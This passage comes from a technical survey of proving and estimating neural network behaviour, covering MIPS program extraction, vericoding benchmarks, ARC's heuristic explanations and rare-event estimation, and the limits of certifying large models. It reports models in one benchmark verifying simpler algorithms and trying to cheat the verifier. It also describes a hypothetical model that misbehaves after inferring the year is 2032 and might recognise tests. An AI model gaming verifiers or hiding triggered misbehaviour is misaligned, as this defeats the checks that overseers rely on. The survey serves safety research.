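3. Turn the hidden states into bits or whole numbers. If the recorded states form 2^b tight clusters, MIPS treats them as b bits. If they lie on a regular grid, it uses their grid coordinates. For example, 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 differ by multiples of 1.5, so they can stand for 1, 2, 4 and 5.
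4. Find formulas. At this point f and g are lookup tables, and MIPS searches for a short formula that reproduces each one, a technique known as symbolic regression. It then puts the formulas into a Python loop.

Without the second step, the program for the sum of the last five numbers is hard to read and full of constants such as 480 and −187, instead of just storing the last five inputs and adding them.

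Researchers had been extracting finite-state machines from recurrent networks since the 1990s. The journal version, *Opening the AI Black Box* (2024), describes MIPS as going further by splitting the states into separate variables and writing the transitions as formulas. This matters for proofs because a formula can replace a very long list of states.

### Adding two binary numbers

One of the networks adds two 10-bit numbers. It reads one bit of each at a time, starting with the lowest, and outputs the sum bit by bit. Its hidden states form four clusters, so MIPS looks for two bits, a and b. There are 4! = 24 ways to label four clusters with pairs of bits, and MIPS keeps the labelling that gives the shortest program. If c and d are the incoming bits, the program is

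next a = b ⊕ c ⊕ d

next b = 1 if b + c + d > 1, otherwise 0

output = next a

The bit b is the carry, and the program is the method of column addition taught in schools. Here it adds 6 (110 in binary) and 3 (11):

| Step | Bit of 6 | Bit of 3 | Carry in | Output | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

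Read from the bottom up, the output is 1001, or 9.

A person can now prove the program correct for numbers of any length. In each of the eight possible cases, b + c + d equals the output bit plus twice the new carry. It follows that after i steps

(value of the output so far) + 2^i × carry = (value of the first i bits of one number) + (value of the first i bits of the other)

This is true at the start, when everything is 0, and each step preserves it. A proof about the network itself would also have to show that the hidden state stays close enough to the right cluster at every step.

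Michaud and colleagues translated the program by hand into Dafny, a language whose verifier checks code against stated conditions. They also wrote the loop invariants, which are facts that stay true on every pass through the loop. Dafny confirmed that the program matches 10-bit addition for every pair of inputs. There are only about a million (2^20) such pairs, so a proof by checking each one would also have been feasible. The specification drops the final carry, so 1023 + 1 = 0 counts as correct.

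Nobody proved that the program matches the network, which would matter only if developers kept running the network.

### What MIPS could not extract

The benchmark had 62 tasks on lists of bits or whole numbers, and the researchers kept only tasks that a network had learned with 100% accuracy. MIPS solved 32 of them. GPT-4 Turbo, a language model that tried to write each program from examples, solved 30 but missed 13 that MIPS solved. More than half of the tasks MIPS solved needed only a linear formula, such as repeating the number from three steps earlier.

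MIPS could fail when a task changed slightly. It extracted a program for addition in base 2 but not in bases 3 to 7, and for a running total modulo 3 but not modulo 4 to 8. Michaud and colleagues identify two main causes of failure. In some networks the hidden states are almost discrete, but noise puts a few wrong entries in the lookup table, so no simple formula fits it. Other networks, such as those that track which number has appeared most often, store information in continuous values that MIPS cannot turn into bits or integers.

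MIPS also did worse on larger networks. It solved no task that needed more than seven numbers in the hidden state, and it failed on all five tasks that needed between 18 and 81. Trying every labelling of the clusters soon becomes impractical, since three bits allow 40,320 labellings and four allow about 2 × 10^13. Michaud and colleagues report that many of the failures were near misses, which better training might fix. They list transformers and much larger networks as future work.

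### Having a language model write the code and the proof

In "vericoding", a person writes a formal specification, and a language model writes a program and a proof that the program meets the specification. This doesn't require interpretability, because nobody examines the model's weights. The program may not resemble anything the model computes internally.

In a second talk, *Provably Safe AI* (published in November 2025), Tegmark proposed that powerful networks learn new algorithms and then vericode what they have learned. He gave vericoding success rates of 82% in Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean, where proofs usually have to spell out more of the argument.

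Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) report these rates in *A benchmark for vericoding*. They usually gave each model five attempts per task and passed back the checker's error messages. They counted a task as solved if any of nine models solved it. The best single models solved 67.5% of tasks in Dafny, 30.9% in Rust (using a verifier called Verus) and 17.9% in Lean. Tegmark also said that success at the easier task of verifying existing Dafny code had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. The 68% is for one model, but the 96% is for several combined, and the best single model reached 89%.

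Results from 2026 depend heavily on the tasks and on how much help the model gets. In *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, a thesis supervised by Tegmark, Yao (2026) reused 423 of the benchmark's Lean specifications, let the model search Lean's mathematics library, and allowed 50 model calls per task. In *AlgoVeri*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) used 77 textbook algorithms and argued that easy tasks had inflated the earlier rates. Some tests covered only part of the job. In *AxDafny*, Breen, Letson and colleagues (2026) included a test in which the system fills in missing proof hints, and in *AutoSpec*, Li and Wang (2026) supplied finished Rust programs and asked only for proofs.

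| Work | System | What it had to write | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bursuc and colleagues | Best single model in each language | Code and proof | Dafny 67.5%, Rust 30.9%, Lean 17.9% |
| Zhao and colleagues | GPT-5.3 Codex | Code and proof for textbook algorithms | Dafny 42.9%, Rust 11.7%, Lean 11.7% |
| Yao | GPT-5.4 | Code and proof for part of the 2025 benchmark | Lean 95.0% |
| Breen and colleagues | AxDafny | Missing proof hints | Dafny 92.7% |
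| Li and Wang | Claude Opus 5.5 | Proof for existing code | Lean 73.0% |

Models have improved quickly. The older Claude Opus 4.5 solved 3.8% of Li and Wang's 159 programs, while Opus 5.5 solved 89.2% of the smaller programs but only half of the larger ones. Li and Wang replaced floating-point numbers with exact ones, so their proofs, like Gross and colleagues' certificates, do not account for rounding.

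*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (Smith, 2026) reports that Anthropic and the company Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries already in use.

### Whether extraction costs performance

Tegmark and Omohundro expect extracted programs to perform as well as the networks they come from. Results from MIPS support this for the 32 tasks it solved, where the programs passed every test. For the other 30, the networks had perfect test accuracy, but MIPS produced no working programs to replace them.

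Those failures are weak evidence against the claim, because people can easily write programs for many of the failed tasks, such as addition in base 3. In those cases, MIPS missed a program that exists. A benchmark of short algorithms cannot settle whether a manageable program exists for a language model.

Vericoding can reduce performance in another way. Zhao and colleagues found that models sometimes verified a simpler algorithm than the one requested. For Union-Find, which tracks which items belong to the same group, some models left out path compression, which speeds up later lookups. The specification covered only the results, so the slower version passed. Gemini 3 Flash produced Dafny solutions that the verifier accepted for 55.8% of the tasks, but the share fell to 40.3% after a second check removed simpler algorithms and attempts to cheat the verifier. A specification could limit running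 time, but someone would have to write that limit and the model would have to prove that its program meets it.

### Tegmark's conjecture about extractable knowledge

A system might be able to explain its own knowledge better than outsiders can read it from the weights. Tegmark conjectures that the fraction of a network's knowledge that can be extracted grows with its intelligence. In the talk, he supports this with the analogy that cats can't code, while people can turn a modest fraction of what they know into programs. If the trend continued, a superintelligent system could turn much more of its knowledge into verified software.

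The analogy is weak evidence because it compares two species that differ in much more than intelligence, and people still cannot write down how they recognise a friend's face. The rising vericoding rates don't test the conjecture either. They measure how often a model can write a program for a given specification, not how much of the model's knowledge such programs contain. MIPS did worse on networks with large hidden states, but that reflects the limits of one method for reading weights from outside. A direct test would take networks of increasing ability, have each one export what it has learned about the same tasks as programs, and measure how much of its performance the programs keep.

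Even if the conjecture is true, the amount of knowledge that stays inside the network could grow. Suppose one system has 100 units of knowledge and can export 10% of it, and a later system has 1,000 units and can export half. The unexported knowledge rises from 90 units to 500. Developers who want the abilities that depend on it would still have a reason to run the network.

### Where the specification comes from

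MIPS can produce a program from examples alone, but proving the program correct requires a specification. For binary addition, Michaud and colleagues could use Dafny's built-in addition as the specification. Bursuc and colleagues' benchmark includes the same task and requires only that the output be a valid string of bits whose value is the sum of the two input values. A language model can try to write a program that meets this requirement without anyone training a network to add.

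Reading an algorithm from weights is therefore most useful when people can state the goal but don't know a good method. Factoring large numbers is one such task. The goal is easy to state, since the answers must be primes whose product is the original number, but finding them quickly is hard. If a network learned a fast method, a verified program that used it would be valuable.

Even for ordinary code, specifications are easy to get wrong. If a specification for sorting requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. Zhao and colleagues checked some of their harder specifications by removing one condition at a time and confirming that unintended programs would then pass. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful solutions and judged about 9% of the specifications too weak and another 15% badly translated from another language.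 In *The proof is in the spec*, an article from a verification company, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as proofs get easier to produce, writing specifications and models becomes the bottleneck. *VeriBench* (2026) similarly finds that, for AI coding agents, stating the right theorem is at least as severe a bottleneck as proving it.

Developers train networks for image recognition and conversation using labelled examples and human ratings because nobody can write a rule that gives the right output for every input. This also limits what can be proved about an extracted program. Proving that a cat-recognition program labels every training picture correctly would establish no more than testing it on those pictures. If the program were instead proved to agree with the network on every input, it would make the same mistakes as the network.

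A language model could write formally verified code to store a chatbot's conversations and check passwords, because people can specify what that code should do. There is no such specification for generating replies, which is the task developers needed a neural network for.

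## Estimating instead of proving when errors compound

Gross and colleagues' shortest proofs about the transformer that finds the largest of four numbers were weak because they had to allow for thousands of tiny errors all adding up in the same direction. ARC, which supported that work, concluded that provable guarantees are unworkable as a long-term goal for large networks. It proposes instead to estimate a network's behaviour from its weights.

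### Why a lack of structure is hard to prove

A proof has to allow for the worst case in every interaction between parts of a network, and each allowance loosens the final bound. Often the errors stay small only because they are uncoordinated, which is very hard to prove. ARC made this argument in 2024 and gave two examples of similar difficulties. Mathematicians then considered a proof that every digit appears equally often in π out of reach, and nobody can prove that the outputs of certain cryptographic hash functions behave randomly, although they look random.

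Informal reasoning handles these cases easily. Someone who treats the digits of π as random will guess that a tenth of them are zeros. ARC calls this kind of argument a heuristic explanation. The person making it treats quantities as unrelated until somebody points out a relationship, and makes the best guess given the relationships found so far. Unlike a proof, the argument can be overturned if someone later finds another relationship.

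### Counting surprise in a small circuit

Without proofs, researchers need another way to judge whether one explanation is better than another. ARC's method, surprise accounting, adds two quantities measured in bits:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

An event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits, so correctly guessing a fair coin flip counts as one bit. The first term counts the coincidences noted in the explanation and corresponds roughly to the length of a proof. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour still is given those coincidences and corresponds to the tightness of a bound.

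ARC demonstrates the method on a circuit with eight true-or-false inputs. Each half of the circuit combines all eight inputs through its own tree of seven AND and OR gates, with NOT gates on some wires, and a final OR gate joins the halves. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 possible input combinations.

| What the explanation points out | Surprise of the explanation | Chance of TRUE on a random input | Surprise given the explanation | Total |
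|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.5 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 0.75 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 0.78125 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 1 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each of the 256 TRUE outputs is as surprising as the result of a fair coin flip, which is 1 bit. An OR gate outputs TRUE for three of its four input combinations, so noticing that the final gate is an OR reduces the surprise of each output to log₂(1/0.75), or 0.415 bits.

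Each wire in the top half has a counterpart in the bottom half, and the NOT gates on these pairs follow a pattern. In the eight pairs nearest the inputs, exactly one wire has a NOT gate. In the other seven pairs, both wires have one or neither does. Specifying these 15 matches takes 15 bits. They imply that counterpart wires start out as opposites, with a correlation of −1. A pair of gates preserves this correlation if one is an AND and the other an OR, and on average destroys it if they are the same kind. Since the explanation does not yet include the gates' kinds, it halves the correlation at each of the three layers, which leaves −0.125 at the final gate. The estimated chance that both halves are FALSE falls from 0.25 to 0.25 × (1 − 0.125) = 0.21875.

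Finally, every AND in one half is matched by an OR in the other, and including this in the explanation takes another seven bits. By De Morgan's laws, NOT (A AND B) is the same as (NOT A) OR (NOT B), so the bottom half always gives the opposite of the top half, and one of them must be TRUE. Unlike the two explanations before it, this one is a proof.

ARC knows that no better explanation is likely, because it built the circuit by choosing the top half at random and then copying and negating that half. In general, ARC compares the total surprise with the amount of optimisation that went into producing the behaviour, and stops looking when the two match. By the same rule, a lookup table is an acceptable explanation of a network that has memorised facts if no other explanation has a lower total surprise.

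The pattern of NOT gates took 15 bits to specify and saved only 15.08, yet the full explanation depends on it. This could be a problem for ARC's plan to find explanations automatically by gradient descent, which follows immediate improvements.

### Estimates for the largest-of-four transformer

ARC has also written a heuristic explanation of the largest-of-four model. It roughly follows the cubic proof but approximates the error terms that the proof bounds. The cubic proof certified 95.31% accuracy for models that are right 99.92% of the time. ARC reports that its estimates are much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds are.

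In Gross and colleagues' measurements, treating the unexplained remainder in the attention scores as random noise gave an estimate much closer to its true size than the shortest proofs did. But the estimate was too low, so it was not a valid upper bound. Similarly, an estimated accuracy of 99.9% doesn't rule out a true accuracy of 90%, even though a lower certified figure of 95.31% does.

### The matching sampling principle

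The obvious alternative to such an estimate is to run the network on random inputs and average the outputs. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) makes this the standard to beat. It requires the estimate to be mechanistic, meaning that it is deduced from the network's structure without assuming that untested inputs resemble tested ones. ARC has no formal definition of the term but gives an example. Suppose a crude analysis of a network with n-bit inputs predicts an average output of 0, but the network outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tested. Sampling gives an estimate of 1, while a mechanistic estimate is 100/2ⁿ, because nothing in the analysis implies that the other inputs behave like those 100. If the network does always output 1, ARC expects a short explanation to exist, and the estimate should change once someone supplies it.

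The matching sampling principle is ARC's conjecture that mechanistic estimates can always do at least as well as sampling. For every network architecture there should be an estimator, and for every setting of the weights an explanation no longer than roughly the weights themselves. Given that explanation and any tolerance ε, the estimator should satisfy

running time ≤ constant × (time to run the network once) / ε²

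(estimate − true average)² ≤ ε² × (variance of the network's output)

These are the time and expected squared error of averaging 1/ε² random runs. As stated, the conjecture has a loophole, since the explanation could contain the answer. ARC closes it by splitting the network's input into a context and a remainder. The explanation is fixed before the context is chosen, and the estimator must do well on average over random contexts.

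ARC believes the conjecture because it thinks a measurable deviation must have a cause. For example, a circuit with 100 input bits might output 1 on 49% of inputs when a simple analysis predicts 50%. About 10,000 samples would reveal the difference. Several gates may share an input. Treating the two brackets in (x₁ AND x₂) AND (x₂ AND x₃) as independent gives a 1/16 chance of TRUE, but they share x₂, so the correct figure is 1/8. An explanation can point out the shared input. Alternatively, only ten of the input bits may matter, and the 49% may be an accident. The explanation can then name those ten bits, and the estimator can check all 1,024 combinations.

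Known structure can also greatly reduce the number of samples an estimate needs. Suppose a catastrophic output requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Their joint probability is 10⁻¹⁸, so finding one case would take about 10¹⁸ samples. Estimating the three probabilities separately would take about 3 million.

An explanation in ARC's sense need not be understandable to a person. ARC expects it to be a formal object for an algorithm to use, which may be as large as the network and just as hard to read. The approach still works from the network's internals, but it no longer aims for people to understand the result.

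### Passing a distribution through a random network

The principle has its strongest support in untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, May 2026) describes an algorithm for MLPs with random weights. It estimates a particular network's average output over Gaussian inputs without running the network on any of them.

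The average output of a neuron is easy to calculate in the first layer. If a neuron computes z = 3x₁ + 4x₂ from two independent inputs with mean 0 and variance 1, then z has variance 3² + 4² = 25 and standard deviation σ = 5. If z is Gaussian, the average of ReLU(z) is σ/√(2π) ≈ 1.99. Later layers are harder because ReLU outputs are not Gaussian and neurons that share inputs are correlated.

The algorithm, called cumulant propagation, describes the activations at each layer by their cumulants. First-order cumulants are the neurons' means, and second-order cumulants are their variances and covariances. Cumulants of third and higher order measure how far the distribution departs from a Gaussian, for which they are all zero. The calculation proceeds as follows:

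1. Start from the inputs, which have mean 0, variance 1 and no other non-zero cumulants.
2. At each weight matrix W, transform the cumulants exactly. A vector of means μ becomes Wμ, and a covariance matrix Σ becomes WΣWᵀ.
3. At each activation function, replace the function with a polynomial that fits it well over the likely range of that neuron's input, and use the polynomial to approximate the cumulants of the output.
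4. After the last layer, read off the means.

The algorithm tracks cumulants only up to some order K. A higher K gives a better estimate but takes longer, because there are nᴷ cumulants of order K in a layer of n neurons. A layer of 256 neurons has 65,536 cumulants of order 2 and 4.3 billion of order 4.

Simply dropping the higher-order terms gives poor results. The covariance between two different neurons is typically about 1/√n, so terms containing high powers of it vanish as the network widens. But a neuron's covariance with itself is its variance, which does not shrink. Wu and colleagues therefore treat cumulants that repeat a neuron separately and more precisely, and for odd K they also track one summary number from the next order up. When they removed these two corrections, the error no longer fell with width.

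One run of the network takes about n² operations, so sampling needs on the order of n²/ε² operations to reach a mean squared error of ε². Wu and colleagues prove that their best algorithm needs only n/ε², a saving of a factor of n. The proof has several conditions:

- The weights are independent Gaussian values with variance 2/n, and the inputs are Gaussian too.
- The number of layers stays fixed as the width grows.
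- The activation functions are polynomials. The authors expect the result to extend to others, and their experiments use ReLU.
- The target ε² shrinks at least as fast as 1/n², but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. At width 256, 1/n² corresponds to the accuracy of about 65,000 samples.

The error in the theorem is an average over random choices of the weights, so the theorem guarantees that the algorithm does well on typical networks of this kind but does not certify the estimate for any single network.

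In experiments at width 256, Wu and colleagues compared their estimates with averages over 2³⁴ (about 17 billion) samples. With two hidden layers, the best versions of the algorithm matched the accuracy of sampling with about a thousandth of the arithmetic operations. With four, they mostly needed 10 to 100 times fewer operations, and in some cases over 100 times fewer. With eight, the algorithm did worse than sampling once K reached 4. The unoptimised code was also often slower than sampling in actual running time.

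ARC acknowledges that its methods break down as networks get deeper, and in 2026 it launched a contest for better ones with the platform AIcrowd. The warm-up round used random networks with eight hidden layers, and Phase 1 raised this to 32 (*Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE*, 2026). One published Phase 1 entry, *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026), uses the same carefully spaced set of inputs for every network instead of using the weights to choose what to examine. It scored 4.2 times better than the Monte Carlo reference. Whether such methods are winning is still unclear, because most high-scoring entries may be unpublished. *A technique census of Phase 1* cites a contestant who found 864 submissions that scored better than their own, nearly all of them undocumented. AIcrowd opened the second phase before the first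 phase's results were final (*Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, 2026), and it closed to entries on 17 October 2026.

### Estimating the probability of rare events

ARC is mainly interested in failures too rare to appear in any sample of practical size. A failure that almost never happens in testing can become common when the inputs change. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes a model that behaves well until it infers that the year is 2032. Testers could give it newspaper articles with altered dates, but a capable model might detect inconsistencies and identify the articles as a test. Someone who can read the weights might find, for example, three neurons that each check one detail of the articles, and see that the model misbehaves if all three fire. They could then estimate the risk without finding an input that fools the model.

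The best results so far again come from random networks. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU in a network of width 256 with a function that outputs 1 when its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so that the average output is the probability of a rare event. They gave the algorithm about as much computation as 5,695 runs of the network. Sampling with that many runs is worse than guessing zero for any event rarer than about 1 in 5,700. The algorithm's relative error stayed below 30% for events 100 times rarer than that, and the algorithm beat every other method tested for events up to nearly 10,000 times rarer.

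On trained language models, methods that analyze the model's internals have not yet given the best estimates. Hilton and a colleague tested methods on transformers with one to four layers and roughly a million parameters, using random tokens as inputs. They estimated the probability that a model would rank one particular token, such as "tree", as the most likely output. These probabilities were between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and each method could use about as much computation as 100,000 runs of the model.

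The best internal method split each recorded final-layer vector into two parts and recombined every first part with every second part, which turned n samples into n² artificial ones. It did better than plain sampling but worse than importance sampling, which draws inputs that make the rare event more likely and then corrects for this. Because the internal method used only the last layer, the result is weak evidence of how well a full analysis of the model would do. It does show that importance sampling is the baseline to beat for trained models.

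### Trained networks with a few hundred parameters

Training makes estimation harder because it builds structure into the weights. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result for random networks to the base case of a proof by induction. Cumulant propagation works for random networks because low-order cumulants describe their activations well. In a trained network, certain higher-order cumulants may matter much more, and the estimator would need advice about which to track. The inductive step would be a method for updating that advice after each training step, which ARC does not yet have.

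ARC's *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026, is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks. It shows how hard even tiny trained networks are to analyze. ARC has spent the most time on recurrent networks that take a list of numbers and output the position of the second-largest.

| Parameters | Length of list | Accuracy | State of ARC's understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
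| 10 | 2 | about 99.99% | Full |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less full |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Partial, with no estimate that competes with sampling |

For a list of two numbers, x₀ and x₁, the second-largest is the smaller one. The 10-parameter network is right if the difference between its two output scores has the same sign as x₀ − x₁. Because the network has ReLUs and no biases, the input plane divides into six wedges, and in each wedge the difference equals a₀x₀ − a₁x₁ for some positive a₀ and a₁. In four wedges, knowing which coefficient is larger is enough to show that the sign is right. In the other two, the network is perfect only if the coefficients are equal, and they differ by about one part in 2,048. The network is therefore wrong on a thin sliver of inputs, 1 in 2π × 2,048, or about 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured error rate.

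The explanation has a surprise of about 40 bits. Checking the signs and sizes of the weights accounts for 14 bits, comparing coefficients in four wedges for 4, and the two near-equalities for 11 each. ARC thinks this plausibly matches the amount of optimisation that training applied, so it considers the network fully understood.

Checking wedges one by one does not scale, because their number grows exponentially with depth. For the 32-parameter network, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks, and roughly matched the efficiency of sampling. For the 432-parameter network, it worked out what five of the 16 hidden neurons do. For example, one holds the largest number seen up to the previous step, and another holds the amount by which the latest number exceeds that maximum. Most of the other 11 have too many strong connections to separate this way. ARC used what it learned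 to build a larger network by hand that is right 99% of the time, which shows how a network could do the task but does not explain how the trained one does it.

The number of parameters alone does not explain the difficulty. The largest-of-four transformer has 8,320 weights, about 19 times as many as the recurrent network, yet Gross and colleagues still proved a useful bound for it. Its weights form a few tables with simple patterns, while the recurrent network applies the same complicated layer ten times in a row.

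ARC challenged other researchers to estimate the 432-parameter network's accuracy as efficiently as sampling does, and said it would consider success a major breakthrough. In the online discussion of *AlgZoo*, one reader described four neurons well with a formula based on the two largest numbers so far and the time since the largest appeared. Another showed that the network reduces to a linear map once you know which ReLUs are active at each step. Both worked partly from observed activations, whereas the challenge requires deducing the accuracy from the weights. Nobody appears to have published an estimate that meets the challenge.

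### What an estimate gives up

A wrong interpretation can make an estimate false, whereas it only loosens a proved bound. The estimate of 10⁻¹⁸ for the three one-in-a-million conditions relies on the conditions being independent. If a single hidden trigger sets off all three, the true probability is one in a million, a trillion times higher. Researchers can often catch such mistakes by comparing the estimate with samples, as Wu and colleagues did. This check is infeasible for the rarest failures, where estimates would be most valuable, because it would take too many samples.

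ARC argues that a sufficiently thorough search for structure can make an estimate reliable. If the conditions are linked, the link has a reason, and finding that reason will change the estimate. It is hard to know when to stop searching. Surprise accounting gives a stopping rule only if one knows how much optimisation produced the behaviour. ARC knew this for the Boolean circuit because it had built the circuit. For a trained network, the number of bits in the weights gives an upper limit on the amount of optimisation, but this limit may be far too high to show that a search is complete.

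An adversary could also make the search hopeless by scrambling a network's weights so that no efficient observer could learn more from studying the finished network than from running it. An ARC researcher, writing in a personal capacity in 2026, notes that most cryptographers believe programs can be scrambled this way, using a technique called indistinguishability obfuscation.

ARC therefore wants to record each piece of structure as it enters the weights during training. It conjectures that an algorithm could build the explanation in parallel with training, using a similar amount of compute. At worst this would roughly double the compute needed, which ARC considers well worth it to avoid a catastrophe.

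The estimator would not check whether the explanation is true. ARC argues that it need not, because the accuracy guarantee would cover the training and explaining procedures together, on average over their random choices. Requiring a checkable explanation could multiply the estimator's running time by the number of parameters. But skipping the check gives up a major advantage of proofs. With proof-carrying code, a recipient can check a proof from an untrusted source. An estimate of this kind is only as trustworthy as the record of the training run, which someone who receives only the finished weights does not have.

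The method for finding structure is also the least developed part of the programme. The same researcher wrote that ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type, and that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag". In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, describes two bets behind its work. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon, so that gradient descent could do both. He puts the odds of that at "less than 50-50". He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. If the approach is going to fail, he sees a significant chance that ARC will find out within six to twelve months.

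## Obstacles at the scale of frontier models

ARC turned from proofs to estimates mainly because worst-case errors compound. Proving something about a frontier model, one of the largest and most capable language models, involves several other obstacles. The most obvious is the amount of computation required, though it is not the most serious.

### Computing cost

Gross and colleagues give formulas for how the computation their proofs require grows with the vocabulary size v, the sequence length k and the model's width d (the number of entries in each token's vector). The table compares their small transformer (v = 64, k = 4, d = 32) with a model where v = 100,000, k = 1,000 and d = 10,000.

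| Proof | Formula | Small transformer | Language-model scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | v^(k+1) · k · d | 1.4 × 10^11 | 10^5012 |
| Cubic | v³k² | 4.2 × 10^6 | 10^21 |
| Sub-cubic | v²k² + v²d | 2.0 × 10^5 | 10^16 |

The formulas leave out constant factors. On the small transformer, the cubic and sub-cubic proofs took about ten times as many operations as the formulas give, so 10^22 and 10^17 operations are more realistic estimates for the larger model. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took about 3 × 10^23 operations. The cubic proof would take about a thirtieth of that, which a large developer could easily run.

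But the formulas apply only to a transformer with a single attention layer. In that layer, the vector that attention reads at each position depends only on one token and its position, so tables with one row or column per token cover every case. In a second layer, each vector also carries information from earlier tokens. If it depended on two tokens, there would be 10^10 possible vectors instead of 10^5, and the cubic proof would take (10^10)³ × 1,000² = 10^36 operations, about three trillion times as many as training GPT-3 took. With three tokens, the proof would take 10^51 operations.

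An interpretation can reduce these numbers by showing that an attention head uses only a small part of each vector, such as the identity of the previous token. The proof then has to bound the effect of everything else in the vector, and those bounds get looser with depth.

### Error growth with depth

If a worst-case error bound triples in every layer, after 50 layers it is 3^50, or about 7 × 10^23, times its original size. The factor of three is only an illustration, and the result depends heavily on it. Growth of 10% per layer would multiply the bound by 117, and growth of 5% by 11. Bounding errors layer by layer in a proof about a deep model is therefore practical only if the bound grows by at most a few percent per layer.

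Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* that layer normalisation limits this growth. It rescales a vector of d entries so that the entries sum to 0 and their squares sum to d. If one entry is z, the others sum to −z, so their squares add up to at least z²/(d − 1). Since all the squares sum to d, z² + z²/(d − 1) ≤ d, which gives |z| ≤ √(d − 1). GPT-2 has d = 768, so no entry can exceed 27.7 in absolute value before the layer applies its learned scaling, however deep the network is.

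A typical entry has a size of about 1, so this ceiling of 27.7 is too loose to be useful in the proof. A range 0.001 wide that tripled in every layer would fill the interval from −27.7 to 27.7 within ten layers.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how certificates weaken with depth in a real language model. They let every entry of a prompt's input vectors change by up to ε, then tried to certify that an attention head would keep giving the most attention to the same token. They also ran an attack that searched for counterexamples. The share of cases where the attack found none is an upper limit on the share any sound method could certify.

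| Model and layer | ε | Certified | Survived the attack | Time per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, first layer | 0.001 | 70.2% | 72.7% | 5 seconds |
| GPT-2, second layer | 0.001 | 47.9% | 78.1% | 22 seconds |
| GPT-2 medium, second layer | 0.0005 | 41.1% | 90.9% | 45 minutes |

The gap between the two percentages grew from 2.5 points in the first layer of GPT-2 to 30 points in the second. Other methods did worse. In the second layer, interval propagation certified 26.9% of cases and CROWN, which α,β-CROWN builds on, certified 0.2%.

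To reach the second layer, the method replaces everything before it with a linear approximation around the prompt. The approximation has one column for each entry of the input, so it has 6,144 columns for eight tokens and would have ten million for 1,000 tokens in a model of width 10,000. The method keeps the 128 most influential columns and combines the rest with the approximation error in a remainder. GPT-2 medium has less than three times as many parameters as GPT-2, but each prompt takes about 120 times as long.

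Zhang and colleagues estimate the size of the remainder from samples and multiply it by a safety factor. Their certificates beyond the first layer are therefore not strictly sound, although attacks found no counterexample in 450 tests. They also derive a remainder that needs no sampling, but on a small four-layer transformer it was at least 75 times as large as the sampled one.

They used the same approach to certify next-token predictions of the full 124-million-parameter GPT-2, and they know of no earlier result of this kind at that size. With ε = 0.002, the predicted token stayed ahead of the rest of the top 20 candidates for 45 of 50 prompts, and ahead of the full vocabulary for 20 of 50. But by their calibration, this is only about 7% of the distance to the nearest different token, so the certified region contains no text except the original prompt.

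Certificates for the first layer need no sampled remainder and can already be informative. Earlier researchers had identified two GPT-2 heads that attend to a previous occurrence of the same name. With ε = 0.0005, Zhang and colleagues certified the attention of one head on all 60 test prompts, but certified the second head on only one prompt. Even without perturbation, the second head attended to the expected name on only 36 of the 60 prompts.

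### What current verifiers can handle

The largest network in the 2026 edition of the annual verification competition was VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The organisers had already used it in 2022, and *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes 25 sets of questions, including some about this network.

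Parameter counts can be misleading, because a verifier's work also depends on how many inputs may vary. In Ladner and colleagues' list of the 2026 networks, one has 67 million parameters but only two inputs, and image generators with up to 68 million parameters have five. The two image transformers have between 68,000 and 76,000 parameters. They label only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly, and their verification problems let each pixel's brightness change by only one step out of 255. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, about 1,300 times as many as VGGNet16 and more than two million times as many as the larger image transformer.

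The best tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions (94%) on the main track in 2026. This result is weak evidence of how well it would handle larger networks. Each set of questions has a time limit, usually six hours, and entrants vote on which sets to include in the main track, so people who propose questions have good reason to choose networks that current tools can handle.

### The unexplained part of a language model

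Even a verifier that could handle a frontier model would need an interpretation to shorten the proof, and existing interpretations are incomplete. Ladner and Althoff note that methods for tracing circuits in the original network do not yet scale to frontier models, so researchers trace them in replacement networks. The result is an attribution graph, a diagram of how features contributed to the output on one prompt.

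Ameisen and colleagues produce graphs that don't explain the attention patterns, which they take as given, or the corrections that make up for the transcoders' errors. Someone reading a graph for a single prompt can treat both as fixed numbers, but a proof about many prompts has to cover every value they could take.

Without the corrections, the replacement model chose a different next token from the original model on about half of the prompts that the original completed correctly but less confidently.

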